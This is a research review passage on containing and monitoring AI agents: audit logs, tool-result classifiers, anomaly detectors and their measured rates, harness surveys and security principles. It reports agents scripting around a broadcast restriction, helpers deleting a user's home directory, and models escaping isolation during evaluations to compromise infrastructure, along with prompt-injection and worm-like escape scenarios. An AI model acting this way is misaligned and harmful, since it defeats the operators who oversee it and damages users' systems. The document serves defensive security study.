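Keeping the log out of the sandbox also protects it from the agent's own code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. Such a file is weak evidence of what happened, because those tools could have deleted or falsified entries. The paper recommends append-only storage that only the agent's runtime can write to. NIST's cybersecurity centre also wants logs that agent systems can't tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

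Separate storage doesn't help if the harness writes something false or leaves something out. Developers often propose a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that later edits become visible. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the coding agent Aider and then made the harness falsify its records in 28 runs. In half the runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

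Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system and states that the system doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

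Comparing a record with a second, independent one detects alterations more reliably than reading it carefully. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones by reading them detected only 49% of the alterations. Dai and colleagues detected more by keeping a separate ledger, outside the harness, of the harness's exchanges with the model and its effects on the environment. They fixed the comparison rules in advance and tested them on runs with GPT-5.5. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, while the check for missing entries flagged 15 of them, all because SWE-agent had actually dropped calls.

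The ledger needs both the record of model traffic and the environment record. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before giving it to the model, so the record of model traffic contained the false result too. The environment record still had the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program failed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide. The tasks in these experiments lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to day-long sessions. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

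For an e-mail assistant, the mail gateway can keep a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three e-mails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. A person may have used the same account, and neither log shows who sent the fourth. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. For another e-mail, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. An agent's own record that somebody clicked "yes" is therefore weak evidence of approval.

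Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim like the firm's.

Complete logs also create risks. They may contain personal data and details of access tokens, which makes them attractive to thieves. Anthropic had a different problem when staff shared the malicious prompt from its phishing exercise in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

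### Inspecting results before the model reads them

In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect each result before it enters the model's context. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant opens a web page with a hidden instruction to forward a contract. The page comes back as a tool result, and a small, fast classifier model examines it. If the classifier detects the instruction, the software can withhold the page from the assistant's model.

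Anthropic prefers live monitoring because a log may be little help afterwards. If the hidden instruction succeeds, the log shows a normal-looking call to an e-mail tool the assistant was allowed to use. Anthropic's claim that no signal remains to be found seems too strong for a log that also stores tool results, since an investigator could still find the instruction on the page. A log of calls alone wouldn't contain the page, and in either case the contract would already have been sent.

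Live inspection delays every result it covers. If each inspection took 0.3 seconds, a task with 200 tool calls would take a minute longer. Anthropic acknowledges the delay and that the classifier misses some attacks, but its account gives no figures for either. Inspecting results also doesn't catch harmful instructions that come from the user, as they did in the phishing exercise.

### What isolation hides

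Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious files and processes. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined the agent also blocked the EDR from examining the files and programs inside, so Cowork appeared on the host computer as a single process.

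Anthropic's remedy at the time was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards. This helps with investigations, but the company acknowledges that it isn't live monitoring. If an administrator collected the logs every hour, an agent could leak a whole folder before anyone saw a record of it.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found the same trade-off when they built a detector for agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. The detector missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. A boundary that keeps an agent away from the rest of a computer can therefore also hide an agent the company doesn't know about.

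A company could run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained full control there might disable it or alter its records. Monitoring the routes in and out is safer, because the host can record changes to shared folders and a proxy can record network traffic. These records don't show what the agent does inside the virtual machine, and knowing only where traffic went can mislead, as it did in the Cowork upload leak. The missing detail may not matter much if the virtual machine holds only one folder and has no network connection, but it matters more once the user connects e-mail and other services.

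### What counts as abnormal?

The support bot's developer can write some rules for spotting abnormal behaviour before launch. For example, an address change without an order lookup is suspicious whatever the customer wrote. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns such rules automatically from gateway logs of normal runs. It works out which tools normally follow which, then uses a model to summarise the conditions for each step. For a hospital triage agent, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The system flags a run if its steps come in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but a step doesn't fit its conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

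In a company's internal security exercise, the monitor detected 132 of 140 deliberately abnormal sequences in an agent with a fixed five-stage workflow. Liu and colleagues don't report how often it flagged normal runs there, so the exercise is a poor guide to false alarms.

The bookkeeper's assistant has no such routine. On Monday it renames files, and on Tuesday it searches her mailbox for the first time because two invoices are missing. A rule that flags new behaviour would flag this legitimate search, but a rule loose enough to allow it might also allow a search that an attacker requested.

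The same action on the same file can be normal or harmful. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied changes to the files in which agents keep their memory, instructions and settings in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. An agent has to update some of these files to do its work, and the operating system may record a malicious update exactly as it records a legitimate one. Broad detectors flagged much of the agents' normal activity, while more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. Canale and Soulis similarly tested two rules based only on processes and connections, and both flagged every harmless program built to behave like an agent but connected to a service without AI.

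#### Measured detection rates

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares how well detectors work on familiar and new tasks. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments scored 0.898 on tasks included in its training data, but 0.640 on new tasks, because it had mostly learned which tools went with which task. With the text of arguments and results, the scores were 0.992 on familiar tasks and 0.891 on new ones. This suggests that monitoring a general agent requires reading the contents of its calls, which reduces privacy.

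The table gives results for the two best models in *TraceAegis* and for one of Zavrak's strongest detectors. The false-alarm rates for *TraceAegis* are calculated from its published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Test | Abnormal or attacked runs detected | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, hospital triage | 96–97% | 3–8% |
| Liu and colleagues, procurement | 93% | 6–7% |
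| Zavrak, 34 tools | 93% | 7% |
| Zavrak, 2,084 tools | 64% | 27% |

The figures are consistent with narrow agents being easier to monitor, but they don't establish it. Zavrak's larger set of tools also came with shorter sessions, subtler attacks and less training data. The choice of model matters too. With the smallest model tested, *TraceAegis* flagged about 36% of normal triage runs, although the agent was just as narrow. No study here runs the same detector on narrow and general versions of one agent, so the contrast is still supported more by argument than by data.

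Claude Code's automated approver, however, rarely blocks harmless commands even though it monitors a general coding agent. It does miss some of the actions it should stop. It compares each action with the user's request instead of with past behaviour, which seems a better approach for an agent whose work keeps changing.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain an attack. At the rates in the table, Zavrak's detector would catch about nine of them with the 34 tools and raise some 700 false alarms. With the 2,084 tools, it would catch about six and raise 2,700. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites other monitors that caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of normal runs. Zavrak's detector also works only after a session has ended, so it couldn't stop an attack, though it could help an investigator choose which sessions to read.

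A developer can often block an unwanted action that she can describe in advance. For example, the support bot's gateway can refuse an address change if the bot hasn't looked up the order, and nobody has to read an alert. Monitoring is more useful for harm that she can't easily write a rule against, such as the bot telling a customer that it has arranged a refund when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for such false claims of success on simulated customer-service conversations. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false claims, and half of its flags were false alarms. At those rates, a reviewer who read the 100 conversations flagged out of 1,000 would find about 50 false claims and miss about 19.

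## How well has containment worked, and will it work for more capable models?

Most of the limits and records described so far exist in some product, but many agents run without them. To measure how well containment works, someone would have to count the agents in use, find out what confines each one, and record how often they do harm anyway. The available evidence is far more limited, consisting of a survey of source code, interviews with builders, and accounts of individual failures.

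### What the code of 70 projects provides

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, using "harness" loosely for all the software around the model. Hu searched code-hosting sites for phrases such as "coding agent", followed references from one project to others, and fixed the list on 23 March 2026. A project normally needed about 500 lines of code and had to do more than pass prompts to a model. Source code was public for 67 projects. For the other three, including Claude Code, Hu used technical documents, papers and, for Claude Code, a leaked copy of the code.

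AI agents searched the code for relevant passages, and people decided how to classify them. When human reviewers rechecked 15 of the projects, they initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

| Isolation | Share of projects | Record of security events | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic log | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured record | 20% |
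| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Tamper-evident record | 5% |

WebAssembly is a program format whose sandbox limits code to the abilities the host program grants it. Structured records show who did what and when, and tamper-evident ones also reveal later edits. The percentages are approximate, since 5% of 70 is 3.5 projects.

The 45% that run commands in a separate process may be less protected than they appear. The process can have limits on memory or running time, but it normally runs under the user's account and can open the same files as the user. If so, 62% of the projects do little or nothing to protect the user's files from the model's commands. Three-quarters keep either no record of security events or only a plain text log, so an investigator would struggle to reconstruct what an agent had done.

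Reading code can reveal limits that product descriptions leave out. Several projects seemed to let agents start further agents without limit, but their code set a maximum depth. The code doesn't show how people run it, though. A company may put a harness with no isolation inside a locked-down virtual machine, or use a harness with containers and give the container the user's whole home folder and a set of keys. Some users will also have switched the protection off.

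The survey also counts every project once, however many users it has. Only six of the 70 projects are products of major AI companies, and Hu lists 16 as variants or relatives of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The survey includes almost none of the private systems that companies build for themselves. The share of agents in use that lack isolation could therefore be much higher or lower than 17%.

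Hu found that projects with more powerful agents did not consistently have better protection. Some gave their agents wide powers with only modest oversight. Precautions did tend to occur together, though. All the projects that used containers also had a component for applying policy rules, compared with 23% of the rest. Another statistic published for the same comparison is impossible if only 31% of projects use containers, so the association is more believable than its reported size.

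### What builders say about safeguards

Interviews give one reason why protection is often missing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between February and May 2026 with 20 people from 12 organizations who build agents for software engineering. Fifteen of them worked at large technology companies. The researchers then tested their findings in a survey with 80 valid responses. They recruited 55 of the respondents through Prolific, a site that finds participants for studies, and the rest through LinkedIn and personal contacts.

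Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might limit an agent's performance, even when they recognized the danger. One interviewee said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed" and deal with problems as they arise. Lyu and colleagues don't say how many of the 20 interviewees described this attitude, so it's unclear how common it is among experienced builders.

In one incident from the interviews, an agent started several thousand helper agents, whose contexts overflowed. The helpers lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Any safety rule in those instructions would have been lost too, but a limit on which folders the agents could write to would have stayed in force.

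In the other incident, an agent in a production system spent nearly an hour writing scripts to get around a restriction on broadcasting messages, and eventually found a flaw that let it do so. The restriction was apparently already enforced in software, so moving a rule out of the prompt is not enough. The software also has to withstand an agent that keeps trying to get around it.

Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk limits "below the prompt layer" by intercepting tool calls, granting least privilege, sandboxing, and requiring explicit human authorization. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated this practice effective. The figure measures opinion, and nobody compared how often agents with and without such limits did harm. It also can't cover all 80 respondents, because 80.8% of 80 is 64.6 people. It probably excludes people who answered "I don't know", since 63 out of 78 would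 give 80.8%.

One rating covers all four measures, so it's unclear which of them builders trust. Still, the rating was the third highest among the twelve practices in the survey. Builders seem to agree broadly on what they should do, but some put it off because it slows their agents down.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks on real products from 2024 and 2025 and identifies the security principles that each product violated. Besides least privilege and complete mediation, there are three other principles. Secure information flow means that private data can't go where it isn't allowed. Tamper resistance means that an agent can't change the components that enforce its limits. The third, called the human weak link, requires designers to plan for users who misunderstand a prompt and administrators who choose the wrong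 setting.

The paper has both a summary table and a description of each attack, and they don't quite match.

| Principle | Attacks, in the summary table | Attacks, in the descriptions | A lesson from one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 | Being signed in to a site shouldn't let an agent carry its data to another site |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 | A tool for testing a web page should open only the network ports it needs |
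| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 | Software should check a model's output before a terminal displays it, because some characters act as commands |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 | An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own security settings |
| Human weak link | 2 | 1 | Few users can judge every page an agent wants to visit |

The summary table and the descriptions differ on three products. For ChatGPT's memory, the table marks information flow and tamper resistance, and the description adds least privilege because the app could contact any server even when the user's request didn't require it. For the code editor Cursor, the description adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. For Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, the table marks the human weak link but the description names only information flow. The order of the principles is the same whichever count is right.

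The ChatGPT case is the most useful example for agents with memory. Text from an outside document or website could enter the memory where the app stored the user's preferences, so a single bad page could affect all of that user's later conversations. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, such as project notes and the state of scheduled tasks, because they reload it every time they start. Memory therefore needs much the same protection as a settings file. An agent may have to write to its memory, but it shouldn't give a stranger's text the same authority as the user's instructions just because that text is stored there.

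In the Cursor case, the attack worked only if the developer had bypassed a safeguard, either by turning off approval for the relevant tool or by letting the editor run automatically. People choose these settings when they want to save time, much like the teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed.

These cases show that well-known products have failed in basic ways, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such failures happen. They are vulnerabilities that security researchers found and reported, not a record of crimes. Ten of the eleven come from one researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. Another researcher's collection might have contained more accidental deletions and fewer data thefts.

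The perfect score for information flow is also less informative than it seems, because the category is broad enough to include an agent that acts on instructions of unknown origin, which covers nearly any prompt injection. The figure for least privilege is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix first. In at least six of the eleven cases, the product had given the agent access that its task didn't require, and developers already know how to remove access.

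#### Why information flow is hard to control

Controlling information flow is much harder. When a model reads material from several sources, nobody can yet tell reliably which of them influenced a particular sentence in its answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the answer must carry the labels of every source. If the bookkeeper's assistant drafts a two-line reply to a supplier with a salary table, the supplier's e-mail and a web page in its context, the reply is labelled both confidential and partly untrusted, even if it only confirms a delivery date. A strict policy would block that reply and, before long, nearly everything else the assistant wrote.

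CaMeL avoids some of this by keeping values in separate variables, but the problem remains whenever one model reads several of them together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much each source contributed, for example by removing it and checking whether the agent acts differently. This would let more legitimate messages through, but it would replace a firm rule with a probabilistic one.

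Policies can also allow exceptions, such as releasing one figure from a confidential report or following the manual for a particular product. A digital signature could support an exception by proving who wrote the manual, but not that the manual was correct or safe to follow.

The researchers expect that separating instructions from data, verifying least-privilege policies and controlling information flow would together eliminate a large share of such attacks. This is a judgement from the cases, since they didn't rebuild the eleven products with these protections and repeat the attacks. For most of the cases, they describe at least part of the necessary defence as an open problem.

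### Checks that come too late

The Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier show that the timing of a trust check matters. Code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project because the program read the folder's settings during start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

This was a failure of complete mediation, and Saltzer and Schroeder had specifically warned about start-up in 1975. The mistake is easy to make because loading a configuration file feels like preparation rather than an action. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer like requests from the internet. A reviewer can check for the problem by listing everything a program reads before its first permission check and asking who could have written each item.

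### The objection from capability

Most failures so far have involved an outsider's instructions or a flaw that a careful developer might have caught. A model that looks for flaws itself would be more troubling. Every sandbox is software, large programs nearly always contain flaws, and models are getting better at finding them. By this argument, a sufficiently capable agent will eventually escape any sandbox its developer builds.

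OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It says the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models.

Agents in separate sandboxes can exchange instructions through any service they share, such as e-mail, Slack or a shared document. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that an instruction that hijacks one agent could make it pass the instruction on to the next through these services, as a computer worm spreads between machines.

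The objection gets stronger as the number of runs grows. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping in a single run. A company that does 100,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If a better model raises the chance to one in 10,000, an escape is almost certain over the same number of runs. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They also leave out an important difference between software flaws and a model's mistakes. An agent can keep using a software flaw it has found until the developer repairs it, and the repair removes the flaw for every model.

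### The reply: draw the boundary around everything

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that the July incident exposed a bad implementation and didn't show that confinement is hopeless. The researchers think the protections covered the obvious routes but left out services the agents shared, which belong inside the security boundary. If a service can pass messages between agents or make requests on their behalf, every use of it needs the same checks as a direct connection. The implementation violated the decades-old principles of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow.

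The researchers also say that developers should treat the model as a possible attacker of the software that confines it. Operating systems already have to meet this demanding standard, because any program may send them any request and they must handle it safely. A tool gateway that works only when the model sends sensible arguments would not meet it.

They give three reasons to prefer explicit rules to a model's good behaviour. First, people can read the rules and explain a refusal by pointing to one. Second, software can check the rules and the code that enforces them against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. Third, if the rules' meaning and enforcement stay the same, removing a permission never makes a previously forbidden action possible. For example, if the support bot may contact only two servers and the developer removes one, the bot can't gain access to a third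 as a result.

Changing a model gives no such assurance. Builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that a provider's update to the model could make an agent better or worse even when they hadn't changed their own code, prompts or tools. The capability objection therefore isn't a good reason to rely on the model's judgement instead. It does cast doubt on the condition "if enforcement stays the same", because permissions can't limit an agent that breaks the software enforcing them.

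### What the reply leaves unanswered

If every breach counts as a failure of implementation, no breach can count as evidence against the principles. In a fair test, designers would declare a boundary complete in advance and then let a capable model seriously try to escape. If the model failed, that would be only limited evidence that the boundary was secure, as Anderson's panel said of human teams. So far the principles have explained failures well after they happened, but there is much less evidence that a team can apply them fully to a large general-purpose system.

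#### Standard parts or custom parts

Bringing shared services inside the boundary also enlarges the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that validation is especially hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services, and recommends minimal, purpose-built components.

Anthropic found that standard parts held up better than software it had written itself, which is a reason to be cautious about custom components. The standard parts were the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines, the filters on requests to the operating system, and gVisor, a sandbox for containers. The custom parts that failed included the proxy in the Cowork upload leak and the code that read settings too early. Anthropic's explanation is that skilled attackers had spent years testing the standard parts.

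A large standard component may thus contain flaws because it has so much code, and a small custom one because nobody has attacked it yet. Evidence from later in 2026 makes standard components look less safe. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an author who tested GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because so many of the machine's features could be exploited, even one as ordinary as a display. The quoted passage gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often such an agent would escape from a well-configured machine. But together with the July escape from Cowork's virtual machine, described earlier, it is a reason not to rely on a virtual machine alone.

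This result is compatible with Anthropic's record, because the standard parts held against the attackers and models its products had faced, and a model with stronger hacking skills is a harder test. A developer can respond by removing features the agent doesn't need, such as the display, and by keeping credentials elsewhere so that an agent that escapes finds little of value.

Custom parts may also be getting harder to review. Of the 20 builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 used coding agents in their daily work, and one said that a week's changes could run to 10,000 or 20,000 lines, so people had started to give up reading them. These remarks concern agent software in general rather than its security components. But a team that wants a reference monitor people can check line by line has to keep that code short and make sure somebody reads it.

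#### Limits that depend on what a model can't do

Containment can also weaken as models improve, because a better model may get around a limit even though the token and the surrounding code haven't changed. Anthropic's reluctance to rely on narrowly scoped tokens, mentioned in connection with Managed Agents, points to this risk.

The builders in the interview study noticed a milder version of this when rules and workarounds they had written for a weaker model became unnecessary and sometimes held back its successor. Lyu and colleagues recommend separating the lasting parts of a harness from those that only compensate for a current model's weaknesses. A security limit that relies on a model's weakness, by contrast, becomes less safe as the model improves. If the payments key isn't in the sandbox, the developer doesn't have to guess how cleverly the agent could use it. If she gives the agent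 a key because it seems "too narrow to matter", she should reconsider that choice with each new model.

#### Boundaries that nobody owns

A company can bring its own package service or shared cache inside a boundary, but not all the e-mail between its assistant and another firm's, because each firm controls only its own side of the exchange. Each assistant's outgoing messages are untrusted input to the other. In Green's scenario, every agent might run in a sound sandbox and still pass on a harmful instruction, because sending and reading messages is part of its job.

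A firm acting alone can do no more than assume that incoming text is hostile, as the designs for narrow agents do, and limit what its assistant may do after reading it. Anthropic warns that companies can fail to be this cautious even among their own agents. If a system trusts a helper agent's report more than a raw web page because the report "came from us", an instruction on the page can gain authority when the helper passes it on.

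#### Permitted actions

An agent may also do harm without escaping its containment. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it is allowed to do with it. In one of its examples, the developers limited which function of a booking system an agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

CoSAI's remedy is to tie each action to a particular person, resource and condition, much as the shop's refund tool checks who owns the order. When one agent hands work to another, the second should never get more authority than the first had. These rules apply equally to weak and strong models. But they have to specify the permitted actions correctly, and a capable model may be better than its developers at finding harmful combinations of them.

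### Holding a model back

If a developer can't limit the damage a model might do, it can decide not to release the model. Anthropic made that decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It expects that releasing models with similar abilities more widely will become appropriate once defenders have hardened critical systems and safeguards have matured, but it says some risk will always remain.

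It makes sense that this condition refers to other people's systems. Anthropic can design the sandbox for its own products, but a customer with access to a model may connect it to a different harness, with different tools and perhaps no sandbox. Hu's survey suggests that many available harnesses would add little protection. The developer then has to rely on the model's own safeguards, on controlling who gets access, and on the defenses of whatever the model might be used to attack.

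Anthropic has continued to release newer models since April, including Claude Fable 5, which outside researchers used in the CaMeL tests described earlier. These releases don't by themselves show that the condition for releasing a model like Mythos Preview has been met, because a newer model may lack the abilities that caused concern or may have stronger safeguards. They also don't show that critical systems have become harder to attack.

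The July incident showed a limit of withholding a model from the public. OpenAI says the main cause was a highly capable research model that it used only internally, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the company's staff still have to run it to find out what it can do. They may turn off some safeguards for those tests, and the sandbox then has to contain the model without them.
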